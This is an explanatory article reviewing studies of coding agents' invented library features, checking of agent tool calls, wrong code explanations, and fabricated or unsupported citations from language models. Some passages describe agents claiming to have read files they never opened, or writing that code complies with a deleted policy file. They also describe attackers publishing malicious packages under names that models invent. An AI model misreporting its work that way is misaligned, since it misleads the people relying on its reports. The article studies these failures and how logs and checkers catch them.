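Maintainers can no longer dismiss most bad reports by searching for a function name. Someone has to understand the code, which takes hours to days per issue, according to Stenberg's October slides.

### Libraries, packages and what a checker can see

Most programs also call functions from libraries, which developers install as packages from public registries. Anyone can add packages to these registries, whereas a repository is closed. If models often recommend a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish a malicious one under that name, and it will then pass a check that the package exists.

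*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) quotes rates of invented packages from a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues: 4% for GPT-4 Turbo and 26% for a small version of Code Llama. Both models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

Their own experiment covers everything a library offers, not only package names. They gave six models programming tasks that required libraries, and between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used something the library didn't have. The measure counts four kinds of Python error: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute and a wrong type. It therefore includes some misuse of real functions as well as invented ones. The models were Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, so again these are no longer the most capable models.

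The study set out to measure how many of these errors static analysis can catch. A static analyzer examines code without running it, as a code editor does when it underlines a mistake. The tools caught between 14% and 85% of the invented library features, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and between 16% and 70% of errors of all kinds. Miranda-Pena and colleagues then checked errors by hand for those that no static method could plausibly catch, and put the upper limit for such methods at 48.5% to 77%.

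The analyzer can easily detect a missing module by looking it up in a list, but a missing method is harder to detect. If a program contains `table = load(path)` and then `table.summarize()`, whether the method exists depends on what kind of object `load` returns, and in Python that can depend on the file it reads. The analyzer has to either guess or give no warning, and guessing produces false alarms. On one set of tasks, about two thirds of the warnings that the analyzer Pyright gave about GPT-4's code were for code without errors.

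An agent that can run its code will usually discover a missing module anyway, because Python stops with an error message. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and found that 9,595 of its 120,801 tool calls (8%) assumed something false about the project. Missing files and wrong paths made up 43% of these calls, and missing modules and symbols another 42%. Such calls occurred in 47% of the runs that failed and 32% of those that succeeded. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

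StateMirror is a program that checks a call before it runs. It works out what must be true for the call to succeed, then inspects the project without changing anything. In one example, an agent is about to run a script containing `from dvc import DVC`, which requires a package called `dvc` that contains something called `DVC`. The package exists but has no `DVC`, so StateMirror returns a warning that identifies the missing symbol. If it can't tell whether a requirement holds, it allows the call to run.

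Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 calls from failed runs of four agents. It flagged 1,011 of the 1,401 invalid calls, a recall of 0.722, and raised 64 false alarms, for a precision of 0.940. The best of three language models used as judges caught 749, with 330 false alarms, and took a median of 18 seconds per call, while StateMirror took 1.5 milliseconds. Most of the invalid calls StateMirror missed had requirements it did not detect, such as those hidden in command-line options or in arguments to library functions.

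StateMirror's precision would probably be lower in everyday use. More than half of the calls in this test were invalid, compared with 8% in the earlier runs. At 8%, only about half of its warnings would be correct if it caught the same share of invalid calls and wrongly flagged the same share of valid ones. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the valid calls in the test were picked for looking like failures, and ordinary ones should be easier to recognize as valid. A false alarm also does little harm if the agent can make the call anyway.

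Agents corrected at least 95% of the calls that StateMirror flagged. On 79 tasks, the tool reduced running time by 16% and token use by 12% without reducing the number of tasks solved. StateMirror checks only what an agent is about to do, but the same tests would suit the agent's final answer to the user. A program can look up in milliseconds whether a file exists, whether it has a line 121, and whether it defines `send_with_backoff`.

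### A correct location with the wrong explanation

Even when all of those tests succeed, the citation may point to the wrong function. The project might define `send_with_backoff` in `net/transport.py` and again in `tests/fakes.py`, where a simplified copy replaces the real one during testing. A citation to either leads to a genuine definition. An agent that opens only the first search result is unlikely to mention the other, which is another reason to ask for the search output.

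The code that runs can also depend on choices made while the program is running, which programmers call run-time dispatch. A line such as `transport.send(request)` calls whichever `send` belongs to the object that `transport` holds at that moment. If a settings file decides between an ordinary connection and a message queue, and each has its own `send`, then "where is `send` defined?" has two correct answers, and the settings determine which one matters. An editor's "go to definition" may list both candidates or show a general version that never runs. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions about repositories, and questions about this sort of code were among the hardest. The models did badly on projects driven by configuration because the answer depended on behavior that no single file contained.

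Line numbers also go out of date as the file changes. The overlap check may not detect this, because it compares the citation with stored pieces that date from the last time the system indexed the project. Naming the function along with its lines keeps the citation useful for longer. Naming the commit, a saved version of the whole project with its own identifier, keeps the line numbers correct permanently, though the reader then sees the code as it was at that commit.

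The most serious problem for someone trying to learn from the answer is that a model can find the right lines and explain them wrongly. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, give an example with a loop that continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. They asked an agent built on Google's Gemini models whether reading `str[i]` was safe. In several runs, its answer addressed the right line but wrongly called the read safe, on the grounds that `i < len` keeps the position within the text. C++ evaluates the two conditions from left to right, so the program reads `str[i]` before it checks that `i` is less than `len`. If the loop starts beyond the end of the text, the first read is out of bounds.

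In another case, the researchers asked the agent whether two pieces of code were equivalent. One called `has_value()` and the other called `IsEmpty()`. The agent assumed from the names that the functions were opposites and wrongly concluded that the code was equivalent. It still reasoned incorrectly after the researchers supplied both definitions, so correctly identifying where the functions were defined would not have helped in this case.

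Sistla and colleagues tried to catch such errors automatically. A language model translates the agent's explanation into facts in Datalog, a logic language, and a solver tests whether those facts establish the conclusion. The test fails if, for example, the agent concludes that two programs are equivalent but its claims leave a difference between them unexplained. The method validated the agent's reasoning on 13 of 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. The agent misjudged 8 of 20 questions about equivalence, and the method caught 6 of those errors.

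The samples are small, and the method checks only whether the agent's conclusion follows from its claims. A full verification would also check that the claims follow from the code, which the paper leaves to future work. An explanation based on a false statement about the code can therefore pass if the conclusion follows from that statement. Someone also has to specify in advance what a correct explanation must establish, which is feasible for a known type of bug but much harder for a question like "how does retrying work here?"

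### Reading the code or remembering it

A model may not need to search a well-known open-source project to answer questions about it. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models answer from memory alone. Four models got the same questions about ten popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, under three conditions: with no access to the repository, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with the full repository.

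A reader can answer most of the questions (528) from the code, and a quarter of these are "where" questions. The answers to another 100 come from the documentation. GPT-5.4 graded each response for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the table gives the average on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model could read | All questions about code | "Where" questions only | Questions about documentation |
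|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Code without documentation | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Code and documentation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The models answered questions about documentation from memory better than questions about code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that design choices and usage are easier to recall than details such as a function's parameters. This is consistent with the likely training data, since tutorials and forum posts often repeat a project's documentation but seldom its internal code. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers produced the two sets of questions in different ways.

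A third of the score is for specificity, which a model can earn by naming files and functions even if they are the wrong ones, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the remembered answers were right. On the documentation questions, the models with no repository access scored between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5 for specificity, but only 2.4 to 3.3 for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues included specificity because they regard concrete file paths as the main evidence that an agent explored the code, but their results show that such paths are weak evidence, at least for famous projects.

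The design also can't show how much of a good answer came from memory when the model had the files. A model that scores 0.50 without the files and 0.86 with them may have taken its whole answer from the files, or it may have recalled the outline and searched for the rest.

Lyu and colleagues tried to write questions that models couldn't answer from memory. They chose 26 lesser-known Python projects, had three strong models answer draft questions without seeing the code, and removed the questions that the models answered well, which left 260. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.3 out of 10 for correctness without the repository and 7.3 with tools for searching and reading it. Some of this gap comes from the filtering, which removed questions that models answered well from memory and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of its three models.

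Lyu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.1 for clarity without the repository and 9.0 with it, so the answers it wrote without seeing the code were nearly as clear as the mostly correct ones it wrote with the repository. Tools also help only a model that can use them. Llama 3.3 70B gained just half a point in correctness from the same tools, and its total score fell slightly.

Lyu and colleagues found that models scored consistently high when asked to identify a file, a symbol or a point in the program's execution, and lower when asked to explain why the code was designed as it was. This agrees with what happened at curl, where AI reports now usually describe a real problem but often get its significance wrong.

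But these high scores don't show how models would handle the programmer's question about `retry_request`. Zhang and colleagues wrote each answer from the code and then derived a question from the answer. Lyu and colleagues kept only questions for which they had a checked answer. Everything the models had to locate therefore existed, and an agent would lose no points on either test by never admitting that its search found nothing.

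### What the agent opened

Since a detailed answer can come from memory, a programmer may ask the agent whether it opened the file at all. The model generates a reply such as "I read `net/transport.py` and confirmed the retry logic" in the same way as the rest of its answer, and it can write that sentence whether or not it opened the file.

The tool log is a different kind of evidence because the software that runs the agent's tool calls writes it, recording each call and its output. If the agent never opened `net/transport.py`, a complete log has no entry for that file. The debugger session in the curl report looked like a log, but no debugger had produced it. So the programmer should check the software's own record rather than a copy in the model's answer, or run the command again.

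The difference matters most when something is missing. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to check the retry code against `docs/retry-policy.md`, which a colleague deleted last month. The agent gets an error when it tries to read the file, and it should report that the file is gone. It could instead guess from what such policies usually contain and write that the code complies. That message would look just like one based on a real comparison, although the log would show the failed read. A team can test its own agent by removing a file, asking for a summary of it, and checking whether the reply mentions that the file is missing.

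The runs that Shan and colleagues studied suggest how much an agent's final message could leave out. They traced 1,606 episodes that began with an invalid command. In 30% of them, the agent never got the command to work, carried on for a median of 18 more steps, and then failed the task. The researchers could establish this only because they had the recorded runs. To test StateMirror, they also replayed each agent's earlier edits to reconstruct the project as it stood just before a given call. This let them check whether a file had existed at that moment, which they could not have done from the agent's own summary of its work.

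A log entry shows that some text reached the model, but not that the answer depended on it. The text may also be only part of the file, because agents often read long files a piece at a time. For example, an agent that ran `sed -n '1,40p' net/transport.py`, which prints the first 40 lines, opened the right file but didn't see `send_with_backoff`, which starts on line 88.

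## References that do not exist

Nobody has a complete list of everything published, so someone who says a medical paper does not exist can only have searched a few incomplete databases and found nothing close enough. Their conclusion depends on how thoroughly they searched and what they counted as a match.

Audits report fabrication rates from about 10% to 98%. Most of that range probably reflects real differences between models, but some comes from how researchers define fabrication. Changing the definition can more than halve the rate for the same set of references.

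### Where an error becomes a fabrication

A fabricated citation points to something that does not exist. If a reference is partly right, a workable test is whether any existing work is recognizably the one described. Suppose the person with migraines is given a real trial's title and authors but the wrong year. A search for the title finds the trial, so the reference is real but contains an error. The answer is less obvious if the title belongs to one real paper and the authors to another, because the reader can still find a paper by its title, but the people named didn't write it.

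Researchers use different rules to decide whether a reference matches a real work. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) counts a work as real if both its title and its authors match, or nearly match, those of an existing work. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares only titles, because it is meant to catch references that nobody can trace. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reference verifiable if its title matches a real paper and it gives an identifier that leads to the same paper. The identifier can be a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a number in PubMed (a database of medical research). M. Z. Naser's audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and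 20 for the year, and accepts a reference that scores at least 80.

| Reference | Walters and Wilder | Xu and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues | Naser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, wrong year | Real, with an error | Valid | Verifiable, with an error | Accepted (80) |
| Real title and year, another paper's authors | Fabricated | Valid | Verifiable, with an error | Accepted (80) |
| Real title, wrong authors and year | Fabricated | Valid | Verifiable, with errors | Hallucinated (60) |
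| Real paper, identifier of an unrelated one | Real | Valid | Partial match | Accepted (100) |
| Real work that the searches miss | Fabricated | Invalid | Fabricated | Hallucinated |

The table assumes that everything not mentioned is correct, including the identifier. The title-only rule is about right for checking a claim, since the title is usually enough to find the paper. It is too lenient for compiling a reference list, where invented co-authors are a serious mistake.

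A year that looks wrong in a citation may be correct, because many papers appear first as a preprint, a version that the authors post before publication, and later in a journal with a different date. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found both versions for 45% of the quantum computing papers they sampled, and accepted the details of either.

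A dead link is also ambiguous because the page may have gone offline or the model may have made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, look up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They call the link stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't. This test wrongly labels a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. It also misses an invented address that happens to open some other page.

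A database search can miss a real paper or return one that apparently doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues describe a published paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a title that did not appear in Google Scholar or a computer science index. The citation had the right authors and conference, but the real title is much longer and begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks". Another reference appears in Google Scholar, but only because several papers cite it. Its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the researchers found no such article in the journal's archives.

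These choices greatly affect the results. Walters and Wilder classed 18% of GPT-4's references as fabricated, but about 38% were either fabricated or had a substantive error. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, 55% of responses were fabricated, and another 28% named a real paper but got some detail wrong.

Naser reports that ten models hallucinated between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references, counting any reference that scored below 80 points as hallucinated. With a cutoff of 65, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%, and the rate for all the references together falls from 42% to 17%. The 17% is probably closer to the share of references to works that don't exist. More than half of the references counted as hallucinated at the higher cutoff scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had a small model with web search check 75 of these, it found that 71 were real.

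### What the audits found

Walters and Wilder did the early study that later papers most often quote. In April 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 subjects, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, and checked all 636 references by hand. If their searches found nothing, they browsed the relevant issue of the journal. They concluded that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, though they cited only 33 in total. For articles, the rate was 73% with GPT-3.5 and 18% with GPT-4. The invented articles nearly always named a real journal, so a familiar journal name doesn't show that the article exists.

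Naser asked ten smaller commercial and open models for at least eight papers on each of about a hundred topics, and told them to cite only papers they were confident existed. GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate of nonexistent references and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. GPT-5 mini also gave less than half as many references as most of the others, which would lower its rate if it left out the ones it was unsure of.

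Naser reports that 55.0% of references were hallucinated when models were prompted for the most influential or "seminal" papers on a topic, compared with 74.1% when they were prompted for recent advances. Both figures are higher than the 42% for all references, which is impossible if the two groups together make up the whole set. The figures may come from a subset that leaves out prompts where the models only had to choose papers from a supplied list, which would raise the rate. But Naser doesn't identify a subset, and the effect size he reports implies a sample of about 69,000 references, which is nearly all of them, so the numbers don't fit together. The direction of the difference is easier to trust, since all ten models did worse on recent works, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

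Naser also reports that no model gave any references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request them, and he concludes that asking for references causes models to fabricate them. But the instructions for those answers included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", so the result shows that the models can follow that instruction, but not what they do when nobody mentions references. Some of the models in Naboulsi's experiment invented references without being asked for any.

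Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and obtained about 332,000 that they could check. The share they classed as invalid ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. Their prompt demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and ruled out explanations and apologies, so a model that could produce only four suitable references could not stop there without breaking the instructions. The researchers call the results a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use.

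They also ran every model with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, which made little difference on average. The share of invalid references was 53% without these settings and 55% with them. ERNIE, Baidu's model, improved by about 8 points, while GPT-5 got worse by 16. This is weak evidence against search, because the researchers used a third-party service's switches, which they warn may not have activated the companies' own search tools. They also changed both settings at once, so we can't tell what effect each one had.

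The audits' results also differ for individual models. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 29% in Naser's audit and 14% in the one by Xu and colleagues, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 34% in the first and 46% in the second. The audits used different subjects, prompts and matching rules, so a rate from one is weak evidence of how the same model would do on another task.

Topaz and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these audits, with release dates up to May 2026, and used a more natural task. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models without web search to supply the missing reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, and Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest, 98.4%. The combined rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35%. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was itself fabricated,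 so there may have been no correct paper to recall, but adjusting for the mix of passages didn't change the conclusions.

Claude Opus 4.8 achieved its low rate partly by declining 52% of the requests. Of the references it did supply, 21% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13%, so a smaller share of its references were fake, but it gave more fake references in total. The better model depends on whether the user would rather have no reference or one that needs checking. Of the 26 models, 24 declined fewer than 3% of requests.

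### Models with web search

Rao and colleagues measured how often models invent web addresses even when they can search. They tested eight search-equipped models and two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They found that 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% didn't open and had no archived copy.

The two kinds of dead link suggest different causes. For four of the OpenAI models, none of the dead links had ever been archived. Search results should have included a few old pages that had since disappeared, so these models may have written the dead addresses from memory. OpenAI's deep research agent had a higher share of dead links, 10%, but about two thirds of them were stale, which suggests that it did search, using a partly outdated index.

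Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than ordinary models with search, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from the one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models. The higher average therefore reflects one system more than deep research in general.

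In a second test, three models answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its worst results in medicine, where 17% of its links were dead, compared with 4% in mathematics. The person with migraines should therefore expect some broken links even from a model that searches.

Checking the addresses before the user sees them fixes most of this. Rao and colleagues gave the models a short program that reports whether an address works and whether the archive has a copy, and let them revise their answers. The share of GPT-5.1's links that were confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

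Rao and Callison-Burch studied a task that should be easier still, because the user has already named a real paper. They gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of each paper and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a standard format that stores each detail of a reference in its own field. Across 931 papers, the models got 84% of the fields right, but only 51% of the entries were entirely correct.

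Only 1.8% of fields were made up, while about 10% were missing, 3.5% were partly right and 1.0% came from another real source. Some entries had a single wrong field. In others, the authors, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had fetched the record of a different paper.

The models searched for 97% of the papers, yet they still did much better on highly cited ones. They got 93% of citation fields right for highly cited papers, 82% for rarely cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. For page numbers, accuracy fell from 93% to 41%. If the models had copied what they found, how well known a paper was should have mattered less, although search engines may also index new papers poorly.

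The best remedy was to have the model write as little of each entry as possible. When a program fetched the official record and the model revised its draft to match it, the share of fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%.

### Which references go wrong

A paper's fame matters even more when models don't use search. In Naser's audit, the real papers that models cited typically had several hundred citations or more, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields. In the 2025 experiment *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. According to Naser's summary, it fabricated 6% of the references on major depression and 28% to 29% of those on less familiar disorders. These results fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models make the most errors on facts that rarely appear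 in their training data.

New papers have had little time to be mentioned elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of references dated 2000 were invalid, and that the share rose steadily to 99% for those dated 2025. This is partly because some of the models had finished training before the newest papers came out, so they could only have cited them correctly by chance.

A reference's position in the list also matters. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics. The first two references in each list were the most accurate. Errors rose sharply at the third and then stayed about the same, which suggests that the models start with the papers they have memorized best. This may also explain why Xu and colleagues saw no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30 references, since most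 entries in all of them come after the third. A request for one or two references should therefore produce a smaller share of fakes than a request for ten.

Studies disagree about which part of a reference is wrong most often. Chen and colleagues found that it was the author list. In lists of 15 references, no model got more than 14% of the author lists right, while the best got 40% of titles right. The citation style made no measurable difference. Topaz and colleagues found that the journal and year were right in over 95% of the verifiable references, but the author list was right in only 52%. Typically the first author was real and the model had invented the rest. Walters and Wilder found wrong authors in only 6% of GPT-4's real references, but wrong dates in 16%.

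Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real only if its authors nearly matched, so they classed references with badly wrong authors as fabricated and left them out of the error count. Topaz and colleagues required a correct identifier, which excludes most identifier errors in the same way. The scoring method for author names also matters. Rao and Callison-Burch found 91% of author fields correct when they compared only the first author's surname, which their prompt had supplied, and 80% when they compared every surname.

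Chen and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside one open model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. They trained a separate probe for each citation field, using the same kind of simple classifier that Naboulsi applied to whole citations. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 at distinguishing correct entries from incorrect ones in its own field, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on one field and tested on another scored between 0.46 and 0.59. The signal that accompanies a wrong author list is therefore of little use for spotting a wrong title in this model. The signals overlapped more in a second model, from Mistral.

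They then searched for neurons, the small units whose outputs a network combines at each layer. They measured how much each of 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output, and fitted a statistical model to pick out the few whose activity best predicted an error. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the runs, which left between 30 and 224 per field.

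Chen and colleagues tested whether these neurons cause errors by changing their activity while the model wrote new references. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons reduced the share of correct titles from 76% to 5%. Switching them off raised it to 83%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 18% to 24%. But the same treatment lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points for publication years and by 6 for venues.

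The neurons clearly affect the output, but they may not be specific to fabrication. Quadrupling the title neurons also reduced correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2%, which looks like general damage. The gains from switching neurons off are small, and each condition covered only about 100 references, so a six-point gain is about six references. Switching off the same number of random neurons made every field worse, which is some evidence that the selected neurons differ from the rest. So far this is a finding about one model, not a practical way to prevent fake references.

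### Matching a reference against a database

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of published papers, calls citation checking "among the easiest hallucination detection problems", because the references are separate items and databases to check them against already exist. A typical program works in four steps:

1. It splits the reference into a title, authors, a year and other fields.
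2. It searches one or more databases for the title.
3. It calculates how similar the best results are to the reference.
4. It accepts the reference if the similarity is above a cutoff.

Suppose a real trial has the title "Oral magnesium for the prevention of migraine in adults", and a model cites it as "Oral magnesium for the prevention of migraine attacks in adults". Naser's method divides the number of words the titles share by the number of different words in both together, which gives 9/10. If the authors and year are right, the score is:

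60 × 0.9 + 20 + 20 = 94

The reference passes easily. If the year is also wrong and earns no points, the score is 74, and this real trial counts as a hallucination in the headline figures.

The same slip can pass or fail under two methods with the same cutoff, here a similarity of 0.9. Xu and colleagues ignore the year and count how many characters must change to turn one title into the other. The extra word and its space make that 8, and the longer title has 63 characters. The usual formula gives a similarity of 1 − 8/63 = 0.87, so the reference fails. Topaz and colleagues double the number of matching characters and divide by the combined length of the titles. That gives 110/118 = 0.93, so the reference goes on to a manual check.

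The program can also accept a study that doesn't exist. If the model invents a companion study by the same team in the same year, with "children" in place of "adults" in the title, the two titles share 8 of 10 words. Naser's score is then 48 + 20 + 20 = 88, which is high enough to pass. False matches are also why Naboulsi had to correct his figures.

The share of flagged references that are fake depends on how common fakes are among the references checked. When Xu and colleagues checked 400 model-written references that their program had rejected, 392 were invalid. They also ran the program on 2.2 million references in published conference papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these and found that 51% were real publications, 19% were websites and other non-academic sources, and 29% were invalid. The program was equally strict in both cases, but about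 half of the model-written references were fake, compared with a tiny fraction of the published ones, so most of the published references it flagged were false alarms.

A flag should therefore prompt a manual search, not an accusation. It helps if the program shows what failed to match, but *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) lists several commercial checkers that return only "real" or "fake", so a mistyped title and an invented paper get the same label.

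### Checking without a database

Another approach is to compare the references that different models cite, because models tend to agree about real papers and invent different fake ones. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited matched a real paper, compared with 87% of those that two models cited and 96% of those that three or more cited. Asking one model the same question three times works similarly. Of the references that appeared only once, 29% were real, compared with 89% of those that appeared at least twice.

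Both methods wrongly reject real papers, especially obscure ones. A real but little-known magnesium trial would look invented if only one model cited it. Both methods also accept some fakes, since about one in nine of the repeated references had no match. Agreement between closely related models is weaker evidence, since GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano gave many of the same titles. Models can also learn the same mistake from the same source. Xu and colleagues traced a wrong title for AugMix, a well-known paper, through 16 published papers, probably back to a website's "cite" button.

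Before most models could search, researchers tried questioning them about their own references. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, proposed consistency checks such as asking the model several times who wrote a paper and comparing the answers. The user asks in separate sessions so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent lists of authors for invented works and accurate lists for real ones.

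The check depends on the model correctly recalling who wrote real papers, and later results suggest that it often doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right author list for only 29% of the verifiable references in the study by Topaz and colleagues. If its invented co-authors changed between sessions, the check would flag many real papers. Comparing only the first author should help, since models usually get that one right. A fake reference could pass if the model gave the same wrong names every time.

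Asking a model whether a reference is real worked worst of all. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, with the same search and reasoning settings as before. The models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. ERNIE did best, at 56%, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references as well as all 50 invalid ones.

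## Does the cited source support the claim?

A program can check whether a link opens or a title exists. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes more work, because someone has to read both and compare them.

The usual test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021). A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage. The hearer doesn't have to believe s, only that P establishes it.

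The hearer also has to know what the statement means in context. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested on its own. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the hearer tests that fuller sentence. A passage giving his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports it, though the hearer has to subtract.

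Support therefore allows some reasoning, and people can disagree about how much. In another of the paper's examples, a passage gives the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A model adds them up and gives 558 minutes for the trilogy. The sum is right, but the passage doesn't state it. The reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and to assume that all three times are for the theatrical versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case and don't settle it.

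The test is clearer when a source covers only part of a claim. If an abstract reports only that magnesium made migraine attacks less frequent, it doesn't support the claim "magnesium makes attacks less frequent and shorter".

A claim that drops a qualification from its source is harder to judge. Suppose the trial gave adults a high dose for twelve weeks, and the model writes "Magnesium reduces migraine attacks." Many readers would accept this as a summary, but a strict reader would object that the trial didn't test children or low doses. If the trial had found an effect only in women whose attacks come with their periods, most readers would probably object.

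Some claims need two sources together. In Buchmann and Gurevych's example of the coup in Kinshasa, only a citation to both documents supports the answer.

### Citation recall and precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned this test into two scores for a benchmark called ALCE. They replaced the hearer with a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another.

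Citation recall is the share of sentences whose citations fully support them. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, support all of it. Otherwise it scores 0.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to this support. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, which means that two things are true:

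- the passage does not support the sentence by itself
- the sentence's other citations still support it when this one is removed

For example, the person with migraines might get this four-sentence answer, based on made-up abstracts:

| Sentence | Abstracts cited | What the abstracts contain | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults taking magnesium had fewer attacks than adults taking a placebo. | 1 and 2 | 1 reports this; 2 measured only how long attacks last | 1 | 1 of 2 |
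| Two trials of attack frequency enrolled 190 people in total. | 1 and 3 | 1 enrolled 80; 3 enrolled 110 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Magnesium also works for children. | 4 | 4 studied only adults | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| The most common side effect is diarrhea. | None | | 0 | None |

Recall = 2/4 = 50%

Precision = 3/5 = 60%

The last sentence lowers recall even if it's true. It doesn't affect precision, because it has no citation to count.

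The precision rule handles partial support badly, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the second sentence also cites abstract 5, a review that mentions the 80 people in the first trial. Either 1 or 5 could now be removed without losing support, so the rule treats both as irrelevant, although the sentence needs one of them. Precision falls to 2/6, or 33%, because the model added a useful source. A person counting every citation that contributes would give 4/6.

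High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. A system that copies the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect recall and precision, so ALCE also measures whether answers are fluent and correct.

An answer can also be correct when its citations don't support it. In one experiment, ChatGPT answered from parametric memory, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one set of factual questions, these answers contained 38% of the expected facts, compared with 40% when ChatGPT had the passages in its prompt. But citation recall was 27% when the software added the citations afterward, compared with 74% when the passages were in the prompt.

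### Which sentences need a citation?

If the sentence about diarrhea doesn't need a citation, recall in the example rises from 2/4 to 2/3. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) took the strictest position and required a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not to another. They exempted only sentences such as a chatbot's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

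Most people probably don't want that many citations. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 participants pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should get a citation. The sentences came from eight categories that Wikipedia editors had flagged, such as vague wording or unsourced medical claims. When a medical sentence was paired with one from another category, participants chose the medical sentence between 57% and 76% of the time, depending on the other category.

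Eleven language models were given the same choices as the participants. The best model agreed with the participants 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models too often picked sentences that editors had tagged "citation needed". Participants picked these 59% of the time, and Llama 70B 75%. Ando and Harada attribute this to the many tagged sentences in training data.

Most models also picked sentences with numbers or people's names less often than participants did. For numbers, the rate was 62% for participants and 48% for Mistral Small, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were within a percentage point of the participants. Missing citations for numbers are a problem for readers because a wrong number is easy to overlook but often easy to check.

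Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. If people often disagree, 63% may be close to the best any model could do.

### From search engines to research agents

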